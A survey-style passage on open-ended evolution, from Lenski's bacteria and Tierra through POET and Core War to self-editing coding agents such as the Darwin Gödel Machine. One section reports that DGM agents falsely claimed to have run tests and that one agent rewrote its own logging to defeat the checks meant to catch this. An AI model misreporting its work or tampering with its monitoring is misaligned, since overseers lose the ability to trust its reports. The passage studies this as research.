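Valiant's model leaves out much of biology. The ideal response never changes and doesn't depend on other organisms, and a class counts as evolvable only if evolution can get close to every target in it. A population that gets halfway to a hard target counts as a failure, though it may be thriving. Kaznatcheev remarked in 2013 that only computer scientists had worked with the model, because its language was foreign to biologists. The model is also of little use for studying endless improvement, since an organism that reaches the ideal response can't improve any further.

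### Moving without gaining

Valiant's rule lets a mutant replace its parent when the two perform about equally well, a change biologists call neutral. Neutral changes can matter when a population is on a plateau, where no single mutation improves performance.

Suppose two dials with ten positions each raise the score only when both are right, and both start out wrong. A search that turns one dial at a time and accepts only improvements will never move. If it also accepts ties, it moves at random among the 99 wrong settings, which all score the same, and finds the right one after 108 tries on average. Once one dial happens to be right, a single turn of the other can complete the pair.

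Redrawing both dials at random would take 100 tries, so neutral change makes the better design reachable but not quick to find. With 20 dials, the plateau would be too large to search. Neutral change helps most when plateaus are small or when many points on them lead to better designs. Many of the steps that led to the EQU function in Avida were neutral.

A neutral mutation can spread quickly if the cells carrying it also have a beneficial mutation, which biologists call hitchhiking. The marker that colours the colonies in Lenski's experiment has no effect on fitness in the glucose broth. In one population that had always produced white colonies, a plate from generation 80,000 had a single red colony among a hundred or so. By generation 80,500 about half were red, and by generation 80,767 all 54 were. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment reports that a mutation had exactly reversed the one-letter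 DNA difference between the two original strains. Since this change was neutral, it must have spread by hitchhiking.

### Fitter, but at what?

A fitness of 1.7 for Lenski's bacteria means that they double 1.7 times as often as their ancestor when the two compete in the experiment's broth. It doesn't imply that they have become more complex or more capable in general, and this fitness is not a proxy for anyone's goal.

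Some of their gains came from losing DNA. Two of the five early mutations tested for frequency dependence were deletions, and one removed the genes for using ribose, a sugar the flasks don't contain. All twelve populations have lost part of that region. *Core Genes Evolve Rapidly in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* found that the genes repeatedly hit by deletions and similar disruptions were mostly nonessential, such as the remains of old viruses. In essential genes, selection more often seemed to favour fine adjustments.

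The bacteria still use most of their chemistry, though, because they have to build every part of a new cell from glucose. *The Origins of Specialization* reports that in the first 2,000 generations the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. In a test of how well it could use a wide range of nutrients, one early clone showed 171 improvements over the ancestor and 32 losses.

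Efficiency has not risen with fitness either. Fink and Manhart note that the bacteria's yield, the amount of living material they make from a given amount of food, has fallen over the experiment. The rule rewards cells that take the glucose before their competitors do, so a cell can win while wasting some of it. This fitness score would be a poor proxy for a manufacturer who wanted the most bacterial material from each gram of sugar.

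One population instead acquired a new ability. After about 31,000 generations, one of its lineages began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The broth had always contained citrate, which the experimenters included only to help the bacteria obtain iron. The change relied on interactions between mutations in several genes, and some of the gene versions that evolved in this experiment are useful only in combination with others. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by generation 60,000, so the innovation was possible under the rule but not likely.

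The 2015 study left the citrate eaters out of the later part of the fitness curve because the standard competition no longer works for them, so the most striking new ability in the experiment contributed nothing to the 5.1% gain. The study also left out two populations that no longer formed colonies researchers could count reliably.

Complexity can rise with fitness when the task requires it. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved small artificial brains for simulated animals that had to get through a maze as fast as possible. Over tens of thousands of generations, the minimum brain complexity found at each level of fitness increased with fitness. Running the maze quickly required a certain amount of circuitry, whereas growing quickly on glucose did not require the genes for ribose.

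## Does improvement last longer when the test changes with the population?

The broth in Lenski's flasks stays the same from day to day, but in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, a program's surroundings were mostly other programs. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, and let it copy itself with occasional errors until the memory was full. After that, the system removed programs to make room, usually the oldest first. Copying was the only criterion, and a line survived if it made copies at least as fast as the system removed them.

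In Tierra, a shorter program takes less time to copy. Some programs soon shrank to about 45 instructions and lost their copying code. Programs could run one another's instructions, so these parasites reproduced by using a neighbour's copying code. When parasites became common and hosts scarce, the parasites declined too, because they could not reproduce without hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others became hyper-parasites, which captured the computer time of any parasite that tried to use their code. The rule never changed, but the way to succeed under it depended on which other programs were around.

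Tierra runs eventually stopped producing novelty and settled into small variations on existing types. A likely reason is that a Tierran program could do little except copy itself, exploit others and avoid exploitation, so a longer program had few new abilities to gain. Later artificial worlds did not solve this problem quickly. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) still describe the explosion of complexity on Earth as beyond anything observed in artificial life.

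### Winning every round and getting nowhere

Tierra is an example of coevolution, in which designs are tested against other designs or tasks that are also evolving. Pagie and Mitchell distinguish coevolution within a single population, whose members compete with one another, from coevolution between populations, where one population serves as the test for another, as hosts do for parasites.

Reynolds's *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* gives a simple example of the first form. Programs steer simulated vehicles in games of tag, and each program's fitness comes from games against several opponents drawn at random from its own population. The method needs no expert player and no definition of good play. It also takes fewer games than a full tournament. With 100 programs, matching every pair takes 4,950 games, while matching each program with six random opponents takes 600.

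A score of this kind is relative, so it can rise without any improvement. Suppose each player in a population has one move that it always plays in rock-paper-scissors, and a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. At first they all play rock. A mutant that plays paper wins every game, and its descendants take over. Scissors then displaces paper, and rock displaces scissors. Each new move starts out with a nearly perfect score. A chart that adds a point whenever a new champion beats the previous one would reach 30 after 30 takeovers, but the population would be playing rock again. Against a fixed panel with equal numbers of all three moves, every champion would have scored ½.

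Keeping old champions as opponents can break the cycle. Once the opponents include all three moves, each move scores ½, and none can take over merely by beating the latest champion. A move that was stronger overall would still score higher. For example, one that beat rock and scissors and lost only to paper would score ⅔.

Coevolution can also stall when one side becomes too strong. If a population of chess beginners plays only grandmasters, every beginner loses and every grandmaster wins, so selection can't pick out the better players on either side. Avida's populations had the same problem when EQU was the only rewarded function, but in coevolution the test may have been suitable a few generations earlier.

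Finally, two sides can adapt closely to each other and still play poorly against everyone else. Their games may look more and more sophisticated, so the weakness shows only when they play opponents from outside the search.

### Mazes that somebody can solve

One way to avoid a hopeless contest is to stop rewarding each side for beating the other. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that had to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one current maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it.

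This rule has no ranking, and unlike novelty search it doesn't need a measure of behaviour or an archive. A maze that no network can solve leaves no descendants, so the mazes can't become much harder than the networks can handle. In a single run, the mazes became more complex, and the two populations produced a broad range of layouts and routes.

But the rule doesn't favour harder mazes. A maze with three turns is as eligible to reproduce as one with thirty, provided some network can solve each. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that complexity can therefore grow only by drift. Once a network has solved a maze, there is no selection for solving it better. The rule also discards any new maze that is slightly too hard for the current networks, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training.

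### Terrains that are neither too easy nor too hard

POET addresses all three complaints by giving each task its own learner and time to practise. The tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot, and each learner is a small neural network that controls the robot's hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

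A run starts with flat ground and a random network. POET then repeats three steps:

1. **It creates terrains.** Once a network scores 200 on its terrain, that terrain can have offspring with, for example, taller stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. POET admits a new terrain only if the network it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there. It gives priority to terrains unlike those it has already had, and retires the oldest when there are too many.
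2. **It trains the networks.** For each network, it tries 512 slightly altered versions on the network's own terrain and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well.
3. **It transfers networks.** At regular intervals, it tests every network on the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visitor beats the resident network, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The lower limit of 50 excludes terrains where a network would fail at once and so learn nothing, and the upper limit of 300 excludes terrains it has already mastered. The limits stay fixed, but the terrains that meet them get harder as the networks improve.

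Wang and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on some of the hard terrains that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts on each terrain, each lasting 16,000 training steps. The best score was 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The networks had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling. This is another case of deception, because a robot learning to jump a gap will probably fall into it many times first.

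In a second comparison, training began on flat ground and gradually added obstacles until the terrain matched one of POET's. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short on the other two. The hardest class combined stumps, gaps and roughness at 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the levels in a standard benchmark.

Both comparisons gave POET an advantage because the targets were terrains it had already solved. The gradual training also received only as many steps as POET had used on the direct line of ancestors leading to each target, which left out the steps POET used on other terrains that might have turned out to be useful. The Picbreeder comparison was uneven in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target, so the results don't establish that it needs the least computation to solve a given terrain.

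In a cleaner test of transfer, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with the transfer step switched off, and those runs solved none of the terrains in the hardest class. With transfer on, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts in each run to replace a terrain's resident network found a better one.

One case shows why a network trained on different terrain may help. On flat ground, a robot had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400 its network was copied to a new terrain with small stumps, where kneeling made the robot stumble, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 a copy of this newer network replaced the kneeling one on flat ground, and with further training it scored 349 there. The kneeling network reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and 3,000 extra iterations without transfer did not change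 its gait in any important way.

### When the supply of new terrains runs out

POET's original terrains could vary only in a few settings, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with a small evolving network that computes the height of the ground at each point, much as Picbreeder's networks compute the shade of each pixel. The network can grow, so in principle it can describe a landscape of any shape.

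This left them without a simple way to tell whether a landscape was new, so they ranked all the robots by how well they did on it. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. If a landscape changes the ranking, it probably poses a new kind of problem. This measure can be used without any information about stumps or gaps, but it took about 82% more computing to produce the same variety as the original, hand-designed measure.

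The measure of progress was the number of terrains that were neither too hard nor too easy when judged against all the networks the run had produced so far, and that some network eventually solved. Old networks stay in the comparison, so a return to an earlier problem doesn't count as progress. By this measure, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still adding terrains at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

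Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited range of terrains. The enhanced version also had a different novelty measure and stricter rules for transfer, so comparing it with the original can't isolate the cause. However, when they tested those two changes separately with the old terrains, variety and difficulty stayed about the same and only the amount of computation changed, which supports their explanation. They attribute the later slowdown to the extra training that hard terrains need, but they expect the enhanced version to level off too, because a two-legged robot can physically cross only so many obstacle courses.

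### Programs that fight the previous champions

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. Any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior's process dies if it reaches a cell containing a certain instruction, so one strategy is to scatter that instruction through memory. Another is for a warrior to make many copies of itself.

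*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. Each round produces one champion, and the next round evolves a warrior to beat all the earlier champions at once. Within a round, the search keeps the best warrior in each cell of a MAP-Elites grid, which groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use.

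A battle between N warriors awards N points at a constant rate, shared among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, each earns 0.5 points in the first half and the survivor earns the remaining 1 point, so the final score is 1.5 to 0.5. This scoring rewards both staying alive and eliminating opponents early.

These points are relative, so the researchers also needed a measure from outside the contest. They define a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or ties one-on-one, without having met them during its evolution. In an early experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of those opponents, but the average warrior managed only 27.9% by itself, so most were specialized to defeat their own opponent.

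Average generality rose over successive rounds against earlier champions in every version tested, including one that used only the latest champion as the opponent in each round. One warrior from these runs beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%. Some of the rise may come from longer searching, since the one-opponent experiment stopped after 1,000 steps, while later champions could build on several rounds.

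Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, which are sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing the number of earlier champions used as opponents from one to ten reduced these cycles by 77%. They also reduced diversity by replacing the grid with a single cell, so that all warriors competed for one place, and the search then found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

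The same memory makes the test change more slowly with each round. Each new champion joins all the earlier ones as an opponent, so the hundredth would be only one of a hundred opponents in the next round. As the runs went on, the champions' results against human warriors changed less from round to round. The researchers had not expected the results to also become more alike across 96 runs that began with different warriors, drifting towards a single all-round style of play. This trend was weak, and the runs had not reached a limit. At the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

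Changing or adding opponents doesn't stop warriors from exploiting faults in the Core War simulator, because such a fault gives a warrior the same advantage against every opponent. Some warriors did exploit these faults, for example by producing astronomically large numbers, and the researchers had to add code to handle these cases.

### A society that changes its problems

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, apply the idea to human culture. In their computer model, one string of binary digits represents a society's technology and another represents its problems, needs and goals. Longer strings represent greater complexity. Effectiveness, E, measures how well the two strings match. It is calculated as E = 1 − d/L, where d is the fewest single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other and L is the length of the longer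 string.

A match produces resources and a mismatch wastes them:

R = (length of problem string) × E − (length of technology string) × (1 − E)

If both strings have 10 digits and differ by two edits, E is 0.8 and the society earns 8 − 2 = 6 units. If they differ by five edits, it earns nothing. Each unit allows one attempt to add, remove or flip a digit in one of the strings. With 100 digits and the same E, the society would earn 60 units, so it could make ten times as many attempts.

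Two settings control selection, one for each string. At a setting of 0.95, the society accepts 5% of proposed changes regardless of their effect, and accepts the rest only if they improve the match. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, starting from strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 units. About 98% of all runs ended when the society ran out of resources.

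- **Weak selection on both strings.** With both settings at 0.01, technology and problems drifted apart and every society collapsed.
- **Very strong selection on both.** With both at 0.99, societies lasted longest on average, but most of them either collapsed or stayed simple, with strings of about 11 digits. A few escaped and kept growing.
- **Strong selection with some randomness.** With technology at 0.95 and problems at 0.80, about 11% of societies lasted the full 10,000 generations, the largest share for any combination.

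Past a critical threshold, growth sustains itself. More complex problems offer more resources, which allow more attempts and so lead to more useful additions. A single bad change also does proportionally less harm in a long string. Below the threshold, a society makes too few attempts to discover that growth is beneficial.

The 98% depends on which settings the researchers chose to include, so it isn't an estimate of how often real societies stagnate. The model also assumes that longer problem strings always offer more resources, without limit. Its more useful result is that most simulated societies still failed to achieve unlimited growth. A rising match can mislead here too, because a society can improve E by changing its problems to suit the tools it already has.

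### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

The maze experiment relies on a minimum bar and the creation of new ways to meet it, two of the four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014. POET's plateau supports their condition that the encoding must not limit complexity, since the search stopped producing new challenges when its terrain settings allowed few more. Soros and colleagues later identified the strictness of the bar as a factor to study separately.

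Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, argues that the answer depends on the kind of novelty wanted. He distinguishes three kinds, which simulated creatures can illustrate:

- **Exploratory.** A creature has legs of a new length. The existing description of the system already covers this possibility.
- **Expansive.** A creature walks on legs in a world where all the others slither. The description has to change, but it already includes the idea of moving over land.
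- **Transformational.** A creature flies where none had left the ground, which requires a new concept.

Each type of novelty becomes a form of open-endedness if it keeps happening and the novelties are adaptive. Exploratory novelty occurs within a fixed space, but that space may be too large for evolution to visit all its good designs in the lifetime of the universe.

Taylor concludes that the usual topics of evolutionary theory, such as how organisms reproduce, vary and affect one another's fitness, explain only exploratory open-endedness. The other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. Parts must be able to combine into wholes with properties the parts lack, or something that evolved for one purpose must also have effects in a different domain, as feathers that keep an animal warm can also catch the air. This would help explain why Tierra's programs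 ran out of new ways to live. But Taylor argues from examples, and none of the experiments above tested whether novelty stops when such a property is removed.

The results from experiments that removed a component are narrower, since each comes from one kind of task. POET needed transfer to solve its hardest terrains, and *Digital Red Queen* did better with a diverse grid and had fewer cycles with a long memory. The cultural model varied selection on both technology and problems, but it is only a model.

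In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of feedback on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a rule. An isolated row of w cells has only 2ʷ possible states, so under a fixed rule it must begin to repeat itself within 2ʷ steps. They call a row open-ended if, while interacting with its surroundings, it avoids repetition for longer than that and follows a path that no single fixed rule could produce. They compared three ways of letting the rule change over time. Rules that depended partly on the row's own state did better than rules driven only from outside, and they were the only ones whose open-endedness didn't decline in larger systems. This gives some support to tests that respond to the population, though the rows have no fitness and don't get better at anything.

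Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the definition. A row driven by random numbers could meet the definition by Adams and colleagues, because it need never repeat or follow a fixed rule. It would fail the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires both lasting novelty and a past that helps an observer predict what comes next. The rock-paper-scissors population also fails that definition, but for lack of novelty, since anyone who has watched one full cycle can predict the rest. For the Core War champions, the answer may depend on what the observer looks at, because their results against human warriors became more alike across runs while their code stayed as varied as before.

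Variety can also be too trivial to matter. Packard and colleagues describe a system by Hintze that never stops producing new entities, although they are all statistically much the same. They also describe Geb, a world where creatures evolve through their effects on one another rather than under a fixed fitness function. When Alastair Channon enlarged the world and the limit on brain size together, the complexity of the most complex creature kept rising, but only logarithmically, so each doubling of both would add the same amount of complexity.

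Wang and colleagues object more generally to relying on opponents alone. Two players coevolving at Go will never learn to write poetry, because the game and its definition of winning stay the same. They conclude that the environment has to change too, and eventually the reward. POET changed the terrain but kept the same reward for moving forward, so it did not test changing the reward.

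## Can evolution improve the process that does the improving?

The researchers wrote POET's reward, its training method and its rules for making new terrains, and these stayed fixed. A search can also change parts like these. It may evolve a solution, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule; a learning procedure, which then finds solutions to new tasks; or the system that proposes the changes, so that a changed system produces the later variants.

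A learning procedure has its own methods and sometimes its own objective, such as an internal reward. The outer selection rule scores only the results, so it can favour good inner methods that nobody described, but it doesn't select against inner faults that leave the score unchanged.

### From empty programs to learning algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole machine-learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program has three parts, of which one sets up a small memory, one makes a prediction from an example, and one adjusts the memory after receiving the right answer. The search could use 65 mathematical operations, roughly at school level, but no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning methods. The system scored each program by letting it learn from some examples and then testing its predictions on others.

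The number of tasks in the score determined what evolved. In one experiment, each task's correct answers came from a small neural network with random weights. When the score covered a single network, evolution wrote that network's weights into the program as constants. No fixed list of weights could fit many networks, so when the score covered as many as 100, evolution produced code that learns the weights from examples by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The researchers had made this experiment easier by fixing the program's length and allowing only the operations such a network needs.

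Even on simple linear tasks, only about one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written one, and evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search. On the neural-network tasks, random search found none.

The search could use all the operations, and it scored programs on small image-classification tasks. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a standard two-layer network on new pairs of image classes. The best of these programs reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the standard network after tuning that used as much compute. It also beat the network on three other image datasets. Real and colleagues removed its unusual features, such as adding random noise to the input, to confirm that these features helped.

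Control experiments showed that the evolved methods suited the conditions of the test. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorising, but none of 30 did with 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved adjustments that shrink as training goes on, compared with 3 of 30 when it was long.

This close fit also caused problems. Some programs set the size of their adjustments using an unrelated quantity that happened to have a good value on the search tasks. The researchers had to find and replace these lines of code by hand before the programs would work well elsewhere.

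### Inner rewards under an outer rule of winning

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved the agents' aim as well as their method. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game, in teams of two. The team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, so the result alone gives almost no information about which actions were good.

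Each agent therefore learned from an inner reward. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own table w giving the value of each event. If ρₜ is the event at time t, training had two levels:

- **Inner:** reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network to increase the expected total of w(ρₜ) over a match, with later rewards counting slightly less.
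- **Outer:** evolution adjusts w so that the resulting agent wins more often.

The system periodically compared pairs of agents. If one was likely to lose to the other, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network, reward table and training settings, with occasional changes of 20% to the values. Early in training, the tables rewarded picking up the opponents' flag highly. Later this reward fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The best inner reward therefore depended on how well the agents already played.

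Agents that received only the result of the match learned nothing. Agents that played against themselves and learned from the game's standard points improved, but levelled off below strong human players. The clearest test of evolved rewards replaced them with the standard points but still trained a population of agents. In a version of the game without opponents, which the agents had not trained on, pairs captured 14 flags per match with standard points and 23 with evolved rewards. With evolved rewards and a network that worked on two timescales, they captured 37.

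The outer rule compared the agents only with one another, so results against opponents from outside the population matter. In a tournament, pairs of the full agents captured 16 more flags per match than pairs of human players. But two professional game testers who studied the agents' favourite routes on one fixed map could beat the agents consistently after six hours. When the map changed every match, the testers won only 25% of the time.

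### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In both these systems, people wrote the program that made the mutations. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will be beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for almost any real change to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its changes instead of proving that they will be beneficial.

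Their system, the DGM, evolves coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains its instructions, its tools and its way of working. Only the code can change. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. A run then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
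2. **Self-editing.** The parent examines records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. **Testing.** The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually gets 50 more, and the strongest agents may get another 140.
4. **Storing.** The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

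On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. They also began making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best one. Engineers already knew these techniques. The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best verified open-source agent designed by people.

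Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never made any. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder.

This second comparison supports keeping old versions but doesn't show that the archive has to be diverse. A search that always returned to its best agent would also recover from a bad change, and *Hill Sampling* did well with that rule. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is better evidence for a broad archive, because it includes two agents that scored lower than their parents and that a search accepting only improvements would have discarded.

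### A fault that only seemed to be fixed

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also had the DGM try to solve a safety problem. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when they had not. The researchers scored the agents with functions that checked their records for such false claims.

One agent scored highly without fixing the fault. It had changed its own record-keeping so that the checks no longer worked as intended. Such exploits were more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

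The GenProg variant that deleted the file of correct answers had a similar effect, but self-editing makes the danger harder to remove. The DGM's checks relied on records produced by the agent's own code, which the agent's task was to rewrite. Hiding the checking functions makes them harder to target, but the agent still controls the records. An agent with a falsely high score is also more likely to become a parent, and then it edits its successors.

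### Judging agents by their descendants

The DGM favours parents that score well, on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming is also good at improving its own code. Choosing parents this way can fail for several reasons. A high score on 60 tasks may be partly luck. An agent may also have reached its score through a design that is hard to extend, as the trained skull network was. Finally, solving someone else's software problem takes a slightly different skill from diagnosing one's own weaknesses.

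*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's score predicts the best score among its descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-editing system, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

Their own system, the HGM, rates an agent by its whole family, which biologists call a clade:

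rating = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants ÷ tests they have taken

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 9 of 30 each. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its two children pass 18 of 30 each. When each agent's results are combined with its children's, A's rating is 48/120, or 0.40, and B's is 60/120, or 0.50, so the search is more likely to choose B as the next parent. Dairy breeders use the same idea when they rate a bull by the milk its daughters give.

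This rating had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score when the agent's own results and the most directly relevant branch were left out of the calculation. Part of that may come from the search itself, because an agent with a high rating gets more descendants, and the best of many tends to score higher than the best of a few.

The HGM's final results were only slightly better than those of the other two systems. All three started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 test attempts, the HGM's best agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, although the HGM also finished first on Polyglot. The difference in computing time was larger. On SWE-bench, the HGM used 517 processor-hours, less than half the DGM's 1,231. Some of this saving came from running edits and tests in parallel, not from the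 new rating.

### Editing the editor

The DGM edits its own code, but it uses a fixed procedure, written by people for programming tasks, to examine past results and choose what the agent should improve. The DGM also depends on its task being programming, because an agent that gets better at programming probably gets better at editing its own code too. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily do so.

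Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that performs the task and the part that makes the changes into one program. It can edit all of its own code, but it cannot change how parents are chosen or how scoring works. They tested it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's task was walking during the search and raising its body as high as possible in the final test. These are the median scores from five runs on tasks kept out of the search.

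| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Editor cannot change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The full system did significantly better than every version except the hand-adapted DGM. Its robots nearly always learned to jump, while the hand-adapted DGM's robots often just stood tall.

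The scores of zero make it look as if the agents learned more about judging papers than they did. A coin toss would get about half the decisions right, and the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. A large part of the gain could therefore come from learning to use the right format. As in the DGM experiments, the version without an archive always continued from its latest agent, so it could not go back after a bad change.

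The most informative experiment tested the evolved editors on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The editors could no longer change themselves, and each had 50 rounds to improve an agent whose initial score was at or near zero.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task-performing part only | 0.10 |
| The editor only | 0.62 |
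| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved editors had gained something useful beyond their original tasks. They had added code to track scores across generations and a memory for lessons from past attempts. In one note, an editor recorded that its last change had gone too far and that the agent now accepted 94% of papers. But the first grading agent also failed to answer in the required format, so some of the gain may have come from the editor having learned to fix this fault quickly.

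### Gains away from the selection benchmark

The highest-scoring of many agents may have scored well partly by luck, so most of these studies also tested the winner on other tasks.

| Search | Score on the search tasks | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench | 20.0% → 50.0% | Polyglot: 14.2% → 28.9% |
| DGM on part of Polyglot | 14.0% → 38.0% | All of Polyglot: 14.2% → 30.7%; SWE-bench: 20.0% → 24.5% |
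| HGM on SWE-bench | 53.2% → 61.4% | Unseen tasks from a related set: 34.8% → 40.1% |
| Hyperagents on part of Polyglot | 14.0% → 34.0% | All of Polyglot: 8.4% → 26.7% |

Every gain was smaller in percentage points outside the search tasks, but none disappeared. The HGM's gain was about 15% of the starting score both on the search tasks and outside them, so its improvement seems to have carried over almost completely. Transfer was weakest from Polyglot to SWE-bench, where a problem may require changes to several files. On unseen tasks, the HGM's agent also scored about the same as SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, when both used the same model. The scores were 40.1% and 39.6%, a difference of one task in about 200.

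The evolved code also worked with other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the DGM's first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and its best agent solved 59.5%. The newer model did no better than the old one in the first agent's code, which suggests that the simple starting design limited the newer model. So the gain was real, but the starting design also left many easy improvements to find.

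### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if each improvement to the editor makes later improvements larger or easier to find. Suppose the first round adds 3 points and each later round adds f times as much as the one before. If f is 1, ten rounds add 30 points. If f is 1.1, they add 48. If f is 0.9, they add 20, and even an endless run adds no more than 30.

A better editor raises f, but f can stay below 1 because the remaining improvements get harder to find. The comparisons with a fixed editor show that letting the editor change helps. They don't show that progress speeds up, because scores may still level off, only later. This is hard to judge on a benchmark with a maximum score, where gains must shrink near the top however much the editor improves.

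In a direct test, *Hyperagents* gave evolved agents from the earlier tasks and the original simple agent 200 rounds each of self-editing on mathematics grading. The evolved agents reached a median of 0.64 and the original agent 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved agents' head start was large after 50 rounds with a fixed editor but small after 200 rounds in which both could edit themselves. The evolved editors had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds without changing themselves, so four times as many rounds with self-editing added only 0.01.

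Higher scores were possible on this task. When Zhang and colleagues started the system from an existing grader that scored 0.67, it reached 0.70. They say their results support the possibility that improvements compound, but do not establish that improvement is unbounded or self-accelerating.

Evolving the search rule also brought modest returns in EvoX. In Oved and colleagues' audit, EvoX with gpt-5-mini finished within a few per cent of the other two evolutionary methods.

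Each system is probably limited by how much of it stays fixed. The DGM, the HGM and Hyperagents all leave the language model's weights unchanged, so they can improve how an agent uses its model but not the model itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the DGM's model, test feedback and other resources are fixed and computable, a single unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including every self-edit. Self-editing may find good agents sooner, but it doesn't extend what the system could compute in principle.

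The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats changing the model and changing the code around it as separate routes to improvement. Changing the code is usually faster and easier to undo, while training the model is slower but can spread a gain across many tasks. Some newer systems combine the two. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to rewrite optimisation methods that contain a trainable network, and a second to edit both the first agent and itself. The methods it found beat recent human-designed ones on three kinds of optimisation problem, but the language model behind both agents again stayed the same.

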